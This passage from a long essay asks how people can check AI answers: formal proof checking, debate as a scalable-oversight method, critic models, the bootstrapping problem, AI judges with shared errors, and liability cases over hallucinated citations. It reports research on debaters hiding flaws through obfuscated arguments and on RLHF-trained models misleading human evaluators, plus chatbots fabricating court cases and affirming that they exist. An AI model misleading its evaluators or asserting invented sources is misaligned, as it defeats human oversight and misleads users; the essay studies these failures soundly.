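Checking a very long proof can depend on a short statement, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this conjecture about prime numbers. He had developed the proof with the company's model Claude. There was no paper, only source code (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), which ran to 17 million lines. One day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers (Mint, *Two separate maths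 groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two tools had also confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. Although that statement depends on the library's definitions, it is only a few lines long, so people could examine it without reading the 17 million lines of code.

IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof. Mathematicians can still be justified in believing the result, much as the woman can know that her medicines are compatible without understanding why. But most people's belief in it rests on testimony, because they take the word of those who ran the checkers.

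Lean can't show that a result is new either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution (The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Lean could have verified those solutions without revealing that they were already published.

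### How debate is supposed to work

Nobody can write most questions about medicines in Lean. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method for questions that a judge can't settle alone:

1. Someone puts a question to two AI systems, and each gives an answer.
2. The systems take turns making short statements, in which they defend their own answer or attack the other one.
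3. A judge who knows less than either system reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both systems learn to argue in ways that win.

In one of their examples, two systems are asked where a user should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The user might never have thought of the passport, but she can check how long an expedited one takes.

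The hope behind debate is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one system presents a calculation with 1,024 steps, and another claims that the result is wrong. The judge can't check every step, but the critic can ask for the value halfway through, say whether the mistake comes before or after it, and repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues make the idea precise with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who gets one system's answer and supporting evidence can settle problems in the class NP, such as confirming a number's factors. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class. It includes the question of who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex.

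Debate could also help the woman check a "yes", which is otherwise hard to check. If one system's answer is that her medicines are compatible, its opponent can win by identifying a single dangerous interaction. If a capable opponent with a strong incentive to find one finds none, that is some evidence that there isn't one.

The weak point is the assumption that the debaters are perfect. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater offers a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to identify the bad step, so the judge has nothing to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate to prevent this, in which one system breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They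 prove that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent needs, but only if the estimates aren't too sensitive to small errors. It is unclear whether ordinary arguments about medicine meet that condition.

### What happened when people tried it

Irving and colleagues' own experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, and the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. That was encouraging, but the debaters could not falsify the pixels they revealed.

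In an early test with language, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of written arguments didn't help people answer hard questions about a passage they had little time to read. Longer exchanges worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which Michael and colleagues had people judge questions about stories they hadn't read. Two human experts who had the story argued for opposite answers and could reveal short quotations from it. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

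Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Model judges who hadn't seen the story got 48% of the questions right unaided and 76% after a debate, and human judges got 60% and 88%. More persuasive debaters also led judges to the truth more often. The study in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters might raise the opposite fear, but in that study nobody was assigned to expose the AI's false claims as they appeared.

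Much of this gain seems to have come from debaters giving judges access to a text they couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic and used weaker models as judges. Judges did better with debate than when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for either side. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. Results on the other tasks were mixed, so debate may add little when the judge can see all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

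More recent results don't change this conclusion much. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. They were about 10% more accurate after reading a debate between two AI systems than after consulting one AI adviser. Sceptics, who most needed correcting, improved by 4.7%, compared with 15.2% for people with mainstream views.

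*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often weaker models could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games, at a capability gap of 400 Elo points. In chess, a player with that advantage scores about ten points out of eleven. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and below 14% for the other three games. Even the rate for debate is a poor basis for relying on an answer about medicines.

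*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found hardly any gain from a more cooperative kind of debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. On seven sets of questions, most of the improvement came from taking the majority answer. Companies and researchers often call this arrangement debate too, but it gives the copies no incentive to look for flaws, so the result is little evidence for or against Irving's proposal.

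### Critics and weaker judges

Even half of a debate, in which one model critiques another's answer for a person to read, is useful. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find bugs in code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

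Imaginary flaws matter a lot when most answers are sound. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are flawed, and a critic objects to 90% of the flawed ones and 30% of the sound ones. Only 180 of its 420 objections (43%) are justified. But only 20 of the 580 answers it passes are flawed, so an answer that gets no objection has a 97% chance of being sound, up from 80%. A pass from the critic is therefore more informative than an objection, provided that people have measured how often it passes flawed answers.

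When a model is trained on a judge's ratings, the judge's weaknesses can also shape the model's answers. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), trained models on ratings and then gave people between three and ten minutes to assess the answers. The training raised the rate at which people mistook wrong answers for right ones by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. It made the answers more convincing but didn't make the models better at the tasks, so the woman's own quick checks may miss such errors too.

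### Two research papers and the people who knew the answer

Often only an expert with plenty of time can check an expert-level answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, the system had six days, $3,000 of model access, additional computing power for experiments, and the open web. It couldn't look up the papers' findings because they weren't public. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the system wrote.

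The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The system had handled the engineering well, reading the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments without human help, but its judgement was poor. In one paper it tried six ways of using signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signals would. The reviewer called this a "huge leap". A program could have confirmed every number in that paper, but the conclusion still wouldn't have followed from them.

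AI reviews had raised many of the experts' objections. The system repeatedly sent its drafts to a copy of itself that saw only the finished document, and over fifteen rounds the copy never recommended acceptance. But the copy mixed the experts' objections with so many minor ones that the system treated them all alike, and it mostly responded by adding caveats. The system also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the stricter reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

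The experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so they weren't neutral. Two papers is also a tiny sample, though a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result. Ordinary peer review avoids some of these biases but is erratic. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees assess the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The experts' reviews were probably more reliable because the experts had already worked on the same questions, but this kind of check is therefore available only for questions that somebody is answering anyway.

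### Questions that no current check covers

The only obstacle to checking some answers is that their owners keep them private. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, another famous question in mathematical physics, but it left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists. Hindustan Times notes that other people can't judge the claim until the committee releases the proof.

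Publication wouldn't help with a forecast of a single distant event, such as whether a new technology will cause mass unemployment by 2050. No one can check the forecast in time to use it, and the forecaster's accuracy on next month's events may not extend to distant ones. Checks also rarely find what a long literature review has left out. Questions about which research is worth doing, or whether less pain is worth a small risk of bleeding, have no answer key. People can check the facts behind such an answer but not the weight given to them.

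If the two medicines are common and the woman is otherwise healthy, a pharmacist can look the pair up in a minute. If one of them is new and she has only one kidney, there may be no entry for the pair and no trial that included anyone like her. In that case, two debaters would have nothing to quote. The pharmacist could still reason from how the body removes each drug, but neither debater could check her conclusion.

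## Can one AI vouch for another?

If neither the woman nor her pharmacist can check a chatbot's answer, she could ask a second AI to check it, or ask the first chatbot whether it is sure. Developers often do something similar, because they couldn't pay enough experts to read everything their models produce. But a check is useless if it gives the same result whether or not the answer is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since he will say yes either way.

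### The driver and her fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published the standard example in 2000, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* sets it out. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable, and she never looks into the tank. One morning she reasons:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge was right this time.

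The next day the gauge reads "¼". She believes the tank is a quarter full and notes that the gauge was right again. After ten days she has recorded ten correct readings and concludes that the gauge is reliable, a form of reasoning philosophers call bootstrapping.

Nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. Yet every step of her reasoning seems justified by reliabilist standards. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing what the gauge reads. The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in believing what it indicates about the tank. The rest is ordinary deduction and induction. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, shows that rejecting the induction from ten cases to a general rule won't solve the problem. If Roxanne already knew that the gauge was either reliable or always wrong, she could reach her conclusion after a single reading.

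Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that it is reliable. He called it the problem of easy knowledge, because such theories make it too easy to learn that a source is reliable. The problem arises even without a track record. Someone who sees a red wall can infer that it isn't a white wall under a red light. The inference is valid, but a white wall under a red light would have looked the same to her, so she hardly seems to have ruled it out by looking.

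Anti-reductionism about testimony faces the same problem if it covers chatbots. Suppose the woman is entitled to believe a chatbot by default. She asks it a hundred questions about medicines, believes each answer, concludes that the chatbot was right each time, and infers that it is an excellent source on medicines. She could also infer from "You can take these two together" that this answer isn't a confabulation. Both conclusions follow from things she was supposedly entitled to believe.

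### Demanding evidence first

The simplest response is that Roxanne went wrong on the first morning, when she believed that the tank was full without any reason to think the gauge reliable. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, defends a qualified version of this view, on which a questionable source's testimony about itself is no worse than its testimony about anything else. Barnett argues that Roxanne's later reasoning is hard to fault if her first belief was justified. If she justifiably believes that the tank is full, and can see that the gauge reads "full", it would be strange for her to suspend judgement about whether the gauge is right.

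The usual objection is that this leads to scepticism. If Roxanne needs evidence about a source before she can believe it, that evidence has to come from another source, which she would also have to check first. She has a limited number of sources, so eventually she will have to go back to one she has already used.

Every test of the senses relies on the senses at some point. To check whether there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, you can look, ask someone else to look, or set up a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photographs. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, therefore accepts some circularity. He argues that the senses' track record can justify us in believing that they are reliable, provided that they *are* reliable and that we don't need to establish this before believing what we see.

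He later admitted that this offers "a stone instead of bread". If crystal balls were reliable, a crystal-ball gazer could give the same argument for them. The argument also can't persuade anyone who seriously doubts the source, because they will doubt the evidence too.

Even if Alston's argument about eyesight succeeds, it gives little support to a chatbot that vouches for itself. He was defending what he called basic sources, whose reliability we can't establish without relying on them. A fuel gauge isn't a basic source, because Roxanne could put a dipstick in the tank, and a chatbot isn't one either, because people can compare its answers with leaflets, databases and trials. So one can demand prior evidence that chatbots are reliable without becoming a sceptic about everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers the view that circular arguments can't restore trust in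 a source once there is reason to doubt it. Anyone who has heard that chatbots make things up has such a reason.

### Tests that cannot fail

Another response is that Roxanne's investigation was not a test. Titelbaum calls an investigation "no-lose" if someone who isn't yet justified in believing a claim knows in advance that the investigation will justify the claim if it is true and won't give her evidence against it if it is false. He holds that no correct theory of justification allows such investigations, an idea he traces through Karl Popper to Francis Bacon.

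In his example, the King of England has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The King orders Giacomo to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he hasn't. Every story Giacomo tells happens to be true. It would be absurd if the King were now justified in believing the rumour, since he would have heard much the same stories if it had been false.

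Someone who asks a chatbot for five reasons why two medicines are safe together may well get five plausible reasons whether or not they are. Any reason she can check is still worth checking, but the fact that the chatbot produced five is no evidence that the combination is safe.

A test can be fair even if it was bound to succeed, as long as, as far as you knew, it could have failed. If you drill for oil where there is some just below the surface, you will find it, but you didn't know that beforehand.

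Ruling out no-lose investigations also has drawbacks. According to Titelbaum, a theory can do so by denying that people are justified in believing everything their justified beliefs entail, which is hard to accept. It can also hold, as the philosopher Crispin Wright does, that we are entitled to treat basic sources such as perception as reliable without earning that right, which leaves nothing to bootstrap. Or it can require that people who lack justification can always tell that they lack it, which externalists won't like.

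### What the probabilities show

One can see what is wrong with bootstrapping without settling these disputes. Suppose Roxanne first thinks her gauge is equally likely to be good or bad. A good gauge gives the right reading 95% of the time, and a bad one half the time. If she compares ten readings with a dipstick, the probability that all ten match is about 60% with a good gauge (0.95¹⁰) and about 0.1% with a bad one (0.5¹⁰). The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the result favours one hypothesis over the other. Here it is about 600, so after ten matches she should be more than 99% confident that the gauge is good.

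If she compares the gauge with beliefs about the tank that she got from the gauge, all ten readings will match whether the gauge is good or bad. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her confidence should stay at 50% no matter how many more readings she takes.

With the same figures, the reading has a 72.5% chance of being right on any given day, halfway between 95% and 50%. That might be enough for her to act as though the tank were full, but the chance that all ten readings were right is only about 30%. Her mistake is to record ten correct readings in a row, which treats ten uncertain beliefs as if they were observations.

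According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Weisberg proposes forbidding this step, which he calls epistemic feedback. The readings alone leave the probability that Roxanne's gauge is good at 50%. If she adds the beliefs she drew from them, the probability seems to rise above 99%, even though those beliefs rest only on the readings. Igor Douven and Christoph Kelp reply in *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) that a complete ban is too strict, and that more modest restrictions would also stop Roxanne from counting her ten matches as evidence that the gauge is good.

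The calculation assumes that the readings themselves give no clue to whether the gauge is reliable. Titelbaum imagines that Roxanne's brother drives or refuels the car before she looks each day, so no sequence of readings would seem odd. Chatbots' answers often do give such clues. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, and those answers alone showed that at least two were wrong. A user can therefore discover that a source is unreliable by comparing its separate answers, provided they don't assume that each one is true.

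### Asking the model whether it is right

Roxanne at least took her readings on different days, whereas what Barnett calls self-verification means directly asking a source whether it is reliable. In one example, Raymond visits an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" The stranger says yes, and Raymond concludes that he is a knight.

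A knight would truthfully say yes, a knave would lie and say yes too, and a fool would say yes half the time. If Raymond began by thinking the three equally likely, a yes should raise his confidence that he has met a knight only from 33% to 40%, because it makes it slightly less likely that the stranger is a fool. If he had asked whether two and two make four, a knave would have said no, so a yes would have raised his confidence to 67%. Raymond would have learned more about the stranger by asking a question whose answer he already knew than by asking about the stranger directly.

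Steven Schwartz, a lawyer, made Raymond's mistake while working on *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit in New York against the airline. ChatGPT had supplied court decisions that supported his client. Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* describes excerpts from the conversation that he later gave the court. He asked whether one of the decisions, *Varghese*, was a real case, what ChatGPT's source was, and whether the other cases were fake. The replies were that the cases were real and could be found in reputable legal databases. According to the law firm Proskauer, ChatGPT's output stated that *Varghese* "does indeed exist". In 2023 a judge fined Schwartz and another lawyer for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

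Schwartz did try to check, which is more than many users do. But he needed a question that would get different answers for real and invented cases. Suppose that 70% of the decisions a chatbot cites are real, and that when a user asks, it confirms 98% of the real ones and 95% of the invented ones. A confirmation then raises the probability that a decision is real from 70% to about 71%. If a search of a legal database finds 99% of real decisions and wrongly seems to find 1% of invented ones, a successful search raises the probability to more than 99%. (These figures are invented to illustrate the point.)

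There were other signs that *Varghese* was fake. Proskauer reports that the judge called its legal analysis "gibberish" and noticed stylistic flaws that the appeals court's decisions don't generally have. The fake decision also cited some real cases, so a lawyer who looked up only those might have felt reassured. Those cases were outside evidence, but they didn't show that *Varghese* was real, because an invented decision can cite real ones.

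A current chatbot with a search tool can do better, since it can look for the case before it answers. The database makes this check worthwhile, so a user should want to see the record itself and not just the chatbot's assurance that it exists.

### Models that grade models

Developers often use one language model, called an AI judge, to grade another's answers, for instance to compare two systems or to produce ratings for further training. Unlike Schwartz's question, this is a real test, because judges do give some answers failing grades. But a judge may rate answers too highly when they resemble its own, a tendency known as self-preference.

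A model that favours its own answers isn't always mistaken, since a strong model's answers may be better. To distinguish justified preference from bias, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming that had verifiable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and much of this preference was justified. But when stronger models were wrong, they were more inclined than weaker ones to prefer their own answer to a better one. This happened less when the judging model reasoned at length before giving its verdict.

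An AI judge's verdicts look good on average because most of its preferences are correct, but it does worst on questions it would have answered wrongly itself. This is a problem for anyone using it to find errors, especially when a model grades its own answers, because all the errors are then on those questions.

Using a different company's model doesn't fully solve this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Struber and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options,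 random choices among them would match only a third of the time. Models with the same maker or a similar design tended to share mistakes, but so did larger, more accurate models from different makers.

All three studies tested models that are now old, and the rates may have changed. A model that shows self-preference can still judge its own work harshly. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the copy of Claude Opus 4.8 that reviewed the system's papers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. But it may still have missed flaws that both copies were prone to miss.

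The effect of shared mistakes is easy to underestimate. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 20% of errors, and both review the same 1,000 wrong answers. The first checker misses 200. If the second checker's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 20% of those 200, so 40 errors (4%) get past both. But if the errors that fool the first checker also tend to fool the second, the second may miss 60% of the 200. Then 120 errors (12%) get past both, three times as many as you would expect from multiplying the two rates.

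Even so, the second checker is useful, since it reduces the errors from 20% to 12%. A third and a fourth may not help as much. If a third checker misses 80% of what the first two missed, 96 errors remain, and these are the ones language models find hardest to detect. The checkers' individual miss rates don't show how much their misses overlap. People can measure that by giving all the checkers the same answers, in which people have already found or planted the errors.

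Agreement between chatbots is also weaker evidence when they share mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions about medicines correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right almost 99% of the time. If the second is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, both are right 85% of the time and both are wrong 5% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time. The woman who consults a second chatbot has gone from 90% to 94%, a much smaller improvement than two independent pharmacists would have given her.

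### When a laboratory's own models do the rating

Companies also use their models to measure what their models can do. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The figure was 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

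Unlike Roxanne's check, these ratings could have come out low, and for February they did, so they carry some information. If a rater exaggerates Claude's contribution by the same factor every month, the 26% is too high but the steep rise is real. If the company switched to a newer rater between the two dates, and the newer one gives Claude more credit for the same work, part of the rise would come from the rater. Having one rater grade both months' work would remove that doubt. People could also rate a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts.

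A model that rates a similar model's work may also miss the errors they both tend to make. If Claude finishes an experiment that has a subtle flaw, a rater with the same weakness may count it as work that Claude led successfully. More ratings by the same model wouldn't reveal the mistake, but an engineer who tried to build on the experiment might find it quickly.

It is hard to say whether a company would want such a figure to be too high or too low, since a high one might attract investors but also alarm regulators. An outside body would still be a better judge of it, provided it didn't simply rely on the same company's models.

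### Where the chain has to end

Few would object to using one machine to check another that works on different principles. Lean's kernel can check a language model's proof because it applies fixed rules of logic and doesn't share the model's tendencies. It can reject the proof, and the features that make a false proof persuasive don't affect it. A second language model has fewer of these advantages, so the value of its approval depends on whether it could have rejected the output, how independent its errors are of the first model's, and whether something other than an AI ultimately supports both.

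That last condition is easy to forget when AI checks are built on one another. Suppose pharmacists grade a set of answers, and a company accepts an AI judge because it agrees with them 95% of the time. The company later replaces it with a cheaper judge that agrees with the first one 95% of the time, then does the same twice more. Every replacement passes its test, but in the worst case the disagreements add up, and the fourth judge agrees with the pharmacists only 80% of the time. Comparing the fourth judge directly with the pharmacists, rather than with the third judge, would reveal this.

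Hardwig required a chain of appeals to authority to end with someone who has the evidence, and the same requirement seems right for a chain of AI judges. The people at the end can check a sample of the verdicts. If pharmacists examine a random 300 of a judge's verdicts and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 1% of verdicts of that kind, because a judge that erred on 1% would make no mistakes in 300 verdicts only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The sample has to include obscure questions as well as common ones.

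The woman can't examine 300 verdicts, but she can get a more useful second opinion than Schwartz did. She should ask a chatbot from another company without pasting in the first one's answer, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may simply agree with that answer. It also helps to ask for a link to any official warning against the combination, instead of asking whether the combination is safe. If the chatbot finds a warning, she can read it on the medicines regulator's own page, and then it hardly matters how reliable either chatbot is.

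## Who is to blame when an AI's answer misleads?

The woman could ask two chatbots, open every link and still take two tablets that make her ill. People who then ask whose fault it was may be asking who believed something without good enough reason, or who should answer for the harm. Either problem can occur without the other. She might trust a careless answer that happens to be true, in which case she lacks a good reason for her belief but nobody is hurt. A patient can also have a bad reaction even though the pharmacist followed the best available evidence.

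### Blame for believing badly

In W. K. Clifford's essay "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), a shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He suspects it needs repairs, but he reminds himself that it has come home safely from many voyages and stifles his doubts until he sincerely believes it is seaworthy. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held that the shipowner had no right to his belief on the evidence he had, and that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

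The shipowner's reason had some weight, since a good track record is evidence. But he also had a defeater, and he was at fault for talking himself out of it. Someone who ignores a warning in the leaflet because they have happily used a chatbot for months makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

The shipowner's belief is a moral matter because it put the emigrants' lives at risk. Some philosophers think there is also a purely epistemic kind of blame, which applies even when a bad belief endangers nobody. For Jessica Brown, blaming someone in this way is roughly judging that they broke a norm of good belief without an excuse, wishing they hadn't, and being disposed to react, for instance by criticising them. Cameron Boult understands it as a change in a relationship. People normally presume that others are careful enough to be worth listening to, and they presume this less of someone who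 has let them down.

Boult's account fits experts who pass on invented references, because people stop taking their word. But a driver who learns that her fuel gauge sticks also stops relying on it, and she isn't blaming the gauge. So a loss of trust is blame only if its target could have done better and had no excuse. Like the driver, a user who gives up on a chatbot after a bad answer stops relying on it without blaming it.

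As Sparrow and Flenady point out, "the machine said so" can be an excuse without being a justification. Suppose a hospital falsely assures a nurse that it has tested a program, and she gives a patient the program's wrong answer. She has a good excuse, and an internalist may add that her belief was justified too, since she had good reason to trust the hospital. Once it comes out that the hospital never tested the program, she can no longer justify believing the answer by citing the program, but she still has an excuse for having passed it on.

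How good an excuse is depends on what the person could have known. Someone who has never heard that chatbots make things up has a better excuse than a lawyer who practises after *Mata v. Avianca*.

### How much checking is fair to expect?

People whose job is to check a machine often do it badly because of what psychologists call automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer over better evidence, even evidence in front of them. This weakens the argument that users should simply check an AI's answers.

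In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

Training may not prevent this. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. The trial was small and used written cases, with far more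 errors than a doctor would normally meet. Both groups had AI help, so the trial measures the harm done by wrong advice, not whether doctors are better off without AI.

A mistake isn't excusable just because it is common. But if trained doctors can't reliably resist a wrong suggestion, it seems unfair to give people a machine that is usually right, tell them to stay alert, and blame them when they don't. It is fairer to ask for a definite step, such as opening the leaflet.

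Even definite steps for checking an answer take time. Suppose a chatbot is right about 99% of someone's questions and each check takes ten minutes. On average, she will spend 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, for every mistake she finds. That much checking is unreasonable for recipes but not for a combination of drugs that might cause internal bleeding.

The reader also has to be able to check the answer. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites the company Oumi's analysis of AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results. With the Gemini 3 model, 91% of the answers were correct, but the pages Google linked to didn't support 56% of the correct ones. A conscientious reader who opened the links would often have been unable to confirm a correct answer.

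### The person who passes it on

It is fair to expect more of someone who repeats a machine's claim to others, especially if they will believe it because of who she is. In 2024 Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, wrote an expert declaration for Minnesota's Attorney General, Keith Ellison, who was defending a state law restricting election deepfakes. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*, the declaration cited two academic articles that don't exist and attributed a third to the wrong authors. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's brief for the other side (2024) quotes Ellison's admission that these were "AI-hallucinated citations".

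Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) reports Hancock's explanation that he had used GPT-4o to help with a first draft and had typed "[cite]" where he meant to add references later. The model filled these gaps with invented references, including one where he had meant to cite his own article, and he didn't notice.

Hancock said that he knew the propositions and agreed with them, so his beliefs about deepfakes may have been justified. But he had no grounds for presenting the invented articles as support. A judge who can't assess research on deepfakes can usually at least look up a reference. An invented reference appears to give her that check, but there is no article for her to find.

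Judge Laura Provinzino excluded Hancock's declaration and wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this court" (Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025)). This criticism is close to what Boult means by epistemic blame. Provinzino didn't object to Hancock's use of AI for research.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses "Whether They Have Used AI"* (2025) quotes her as accepting Ellison's word that his office hadn't known about the fake citations. But she reminded the lawyers that they are personally responsible for what they file and can't delegate that responsibility, and suggested that they may now have to ask their experts whether they used AI and how they verified its output. That seems fair, because any lawyer could have searched for the title of an article, even if few could judge a theory about why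 deepfakes persuade people.

In a 2026 case in federal court in Washington State, the lawyer was more deeply involved. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that she eventually conceded she had helped prepare the expert reports, and that the inaccurate citations came from two AI tools she claimed not to know how to use. The experts apparently hadn't checked the citations either. Not understanding a tool is a poor excuse for someone who was free not to use it, though it may excuse someone whose employer required it. The court found that the citations made the expert's opinion inherently unreliable and excluded it.

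Courts have been more lenient when the AI played a smaller part. In music publishers' copyright suit against Anthropic, a defence expert's declaration cited a nonexistent article because someone had used a language model to format the references. The intended article did exist, and the declaration linked to it correctly elsewhere. The court struck out only one paragraph, but it counted the error against the credibility of the whole declaration.

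Greenberg Traurig describes two further cases in which experts used a chatbot to double-check their work. A New York court rejected a valuation whose author couldn't remember what he had typed or explain the chatbot's sources. A federal court in New York accepted an expert who had written his report from decades of experience before he asked a chatbot about it. The second expert could defend his conclusions without mentioning the chatbot, so he already had reason to believe anything it led him to believe.

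Nobody knows how often invented material reaches the courts. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with it, which listed several hundred from around the world by the end of 2025. Most involve lawyers or people representing themselves, not expert witnesses. The count leaves out filings in which nobody noticed the problem, and it is growing partly because judges have learned to look for invented material.

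### The company that puts a chatbot on its website

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. When Moffatt asked about bereavement fares, the site's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt took the flight and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the application.

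According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot is just part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything there, including both fixed pages and the chatbot's answers. Nickel had reached much the same conclusion about his imagined airline eleven years earlier.

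To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that relying on it was reasonable and had caused a loss. Air Canada pointed out that the correct information was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should double-check one part of its website against another, or why the page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

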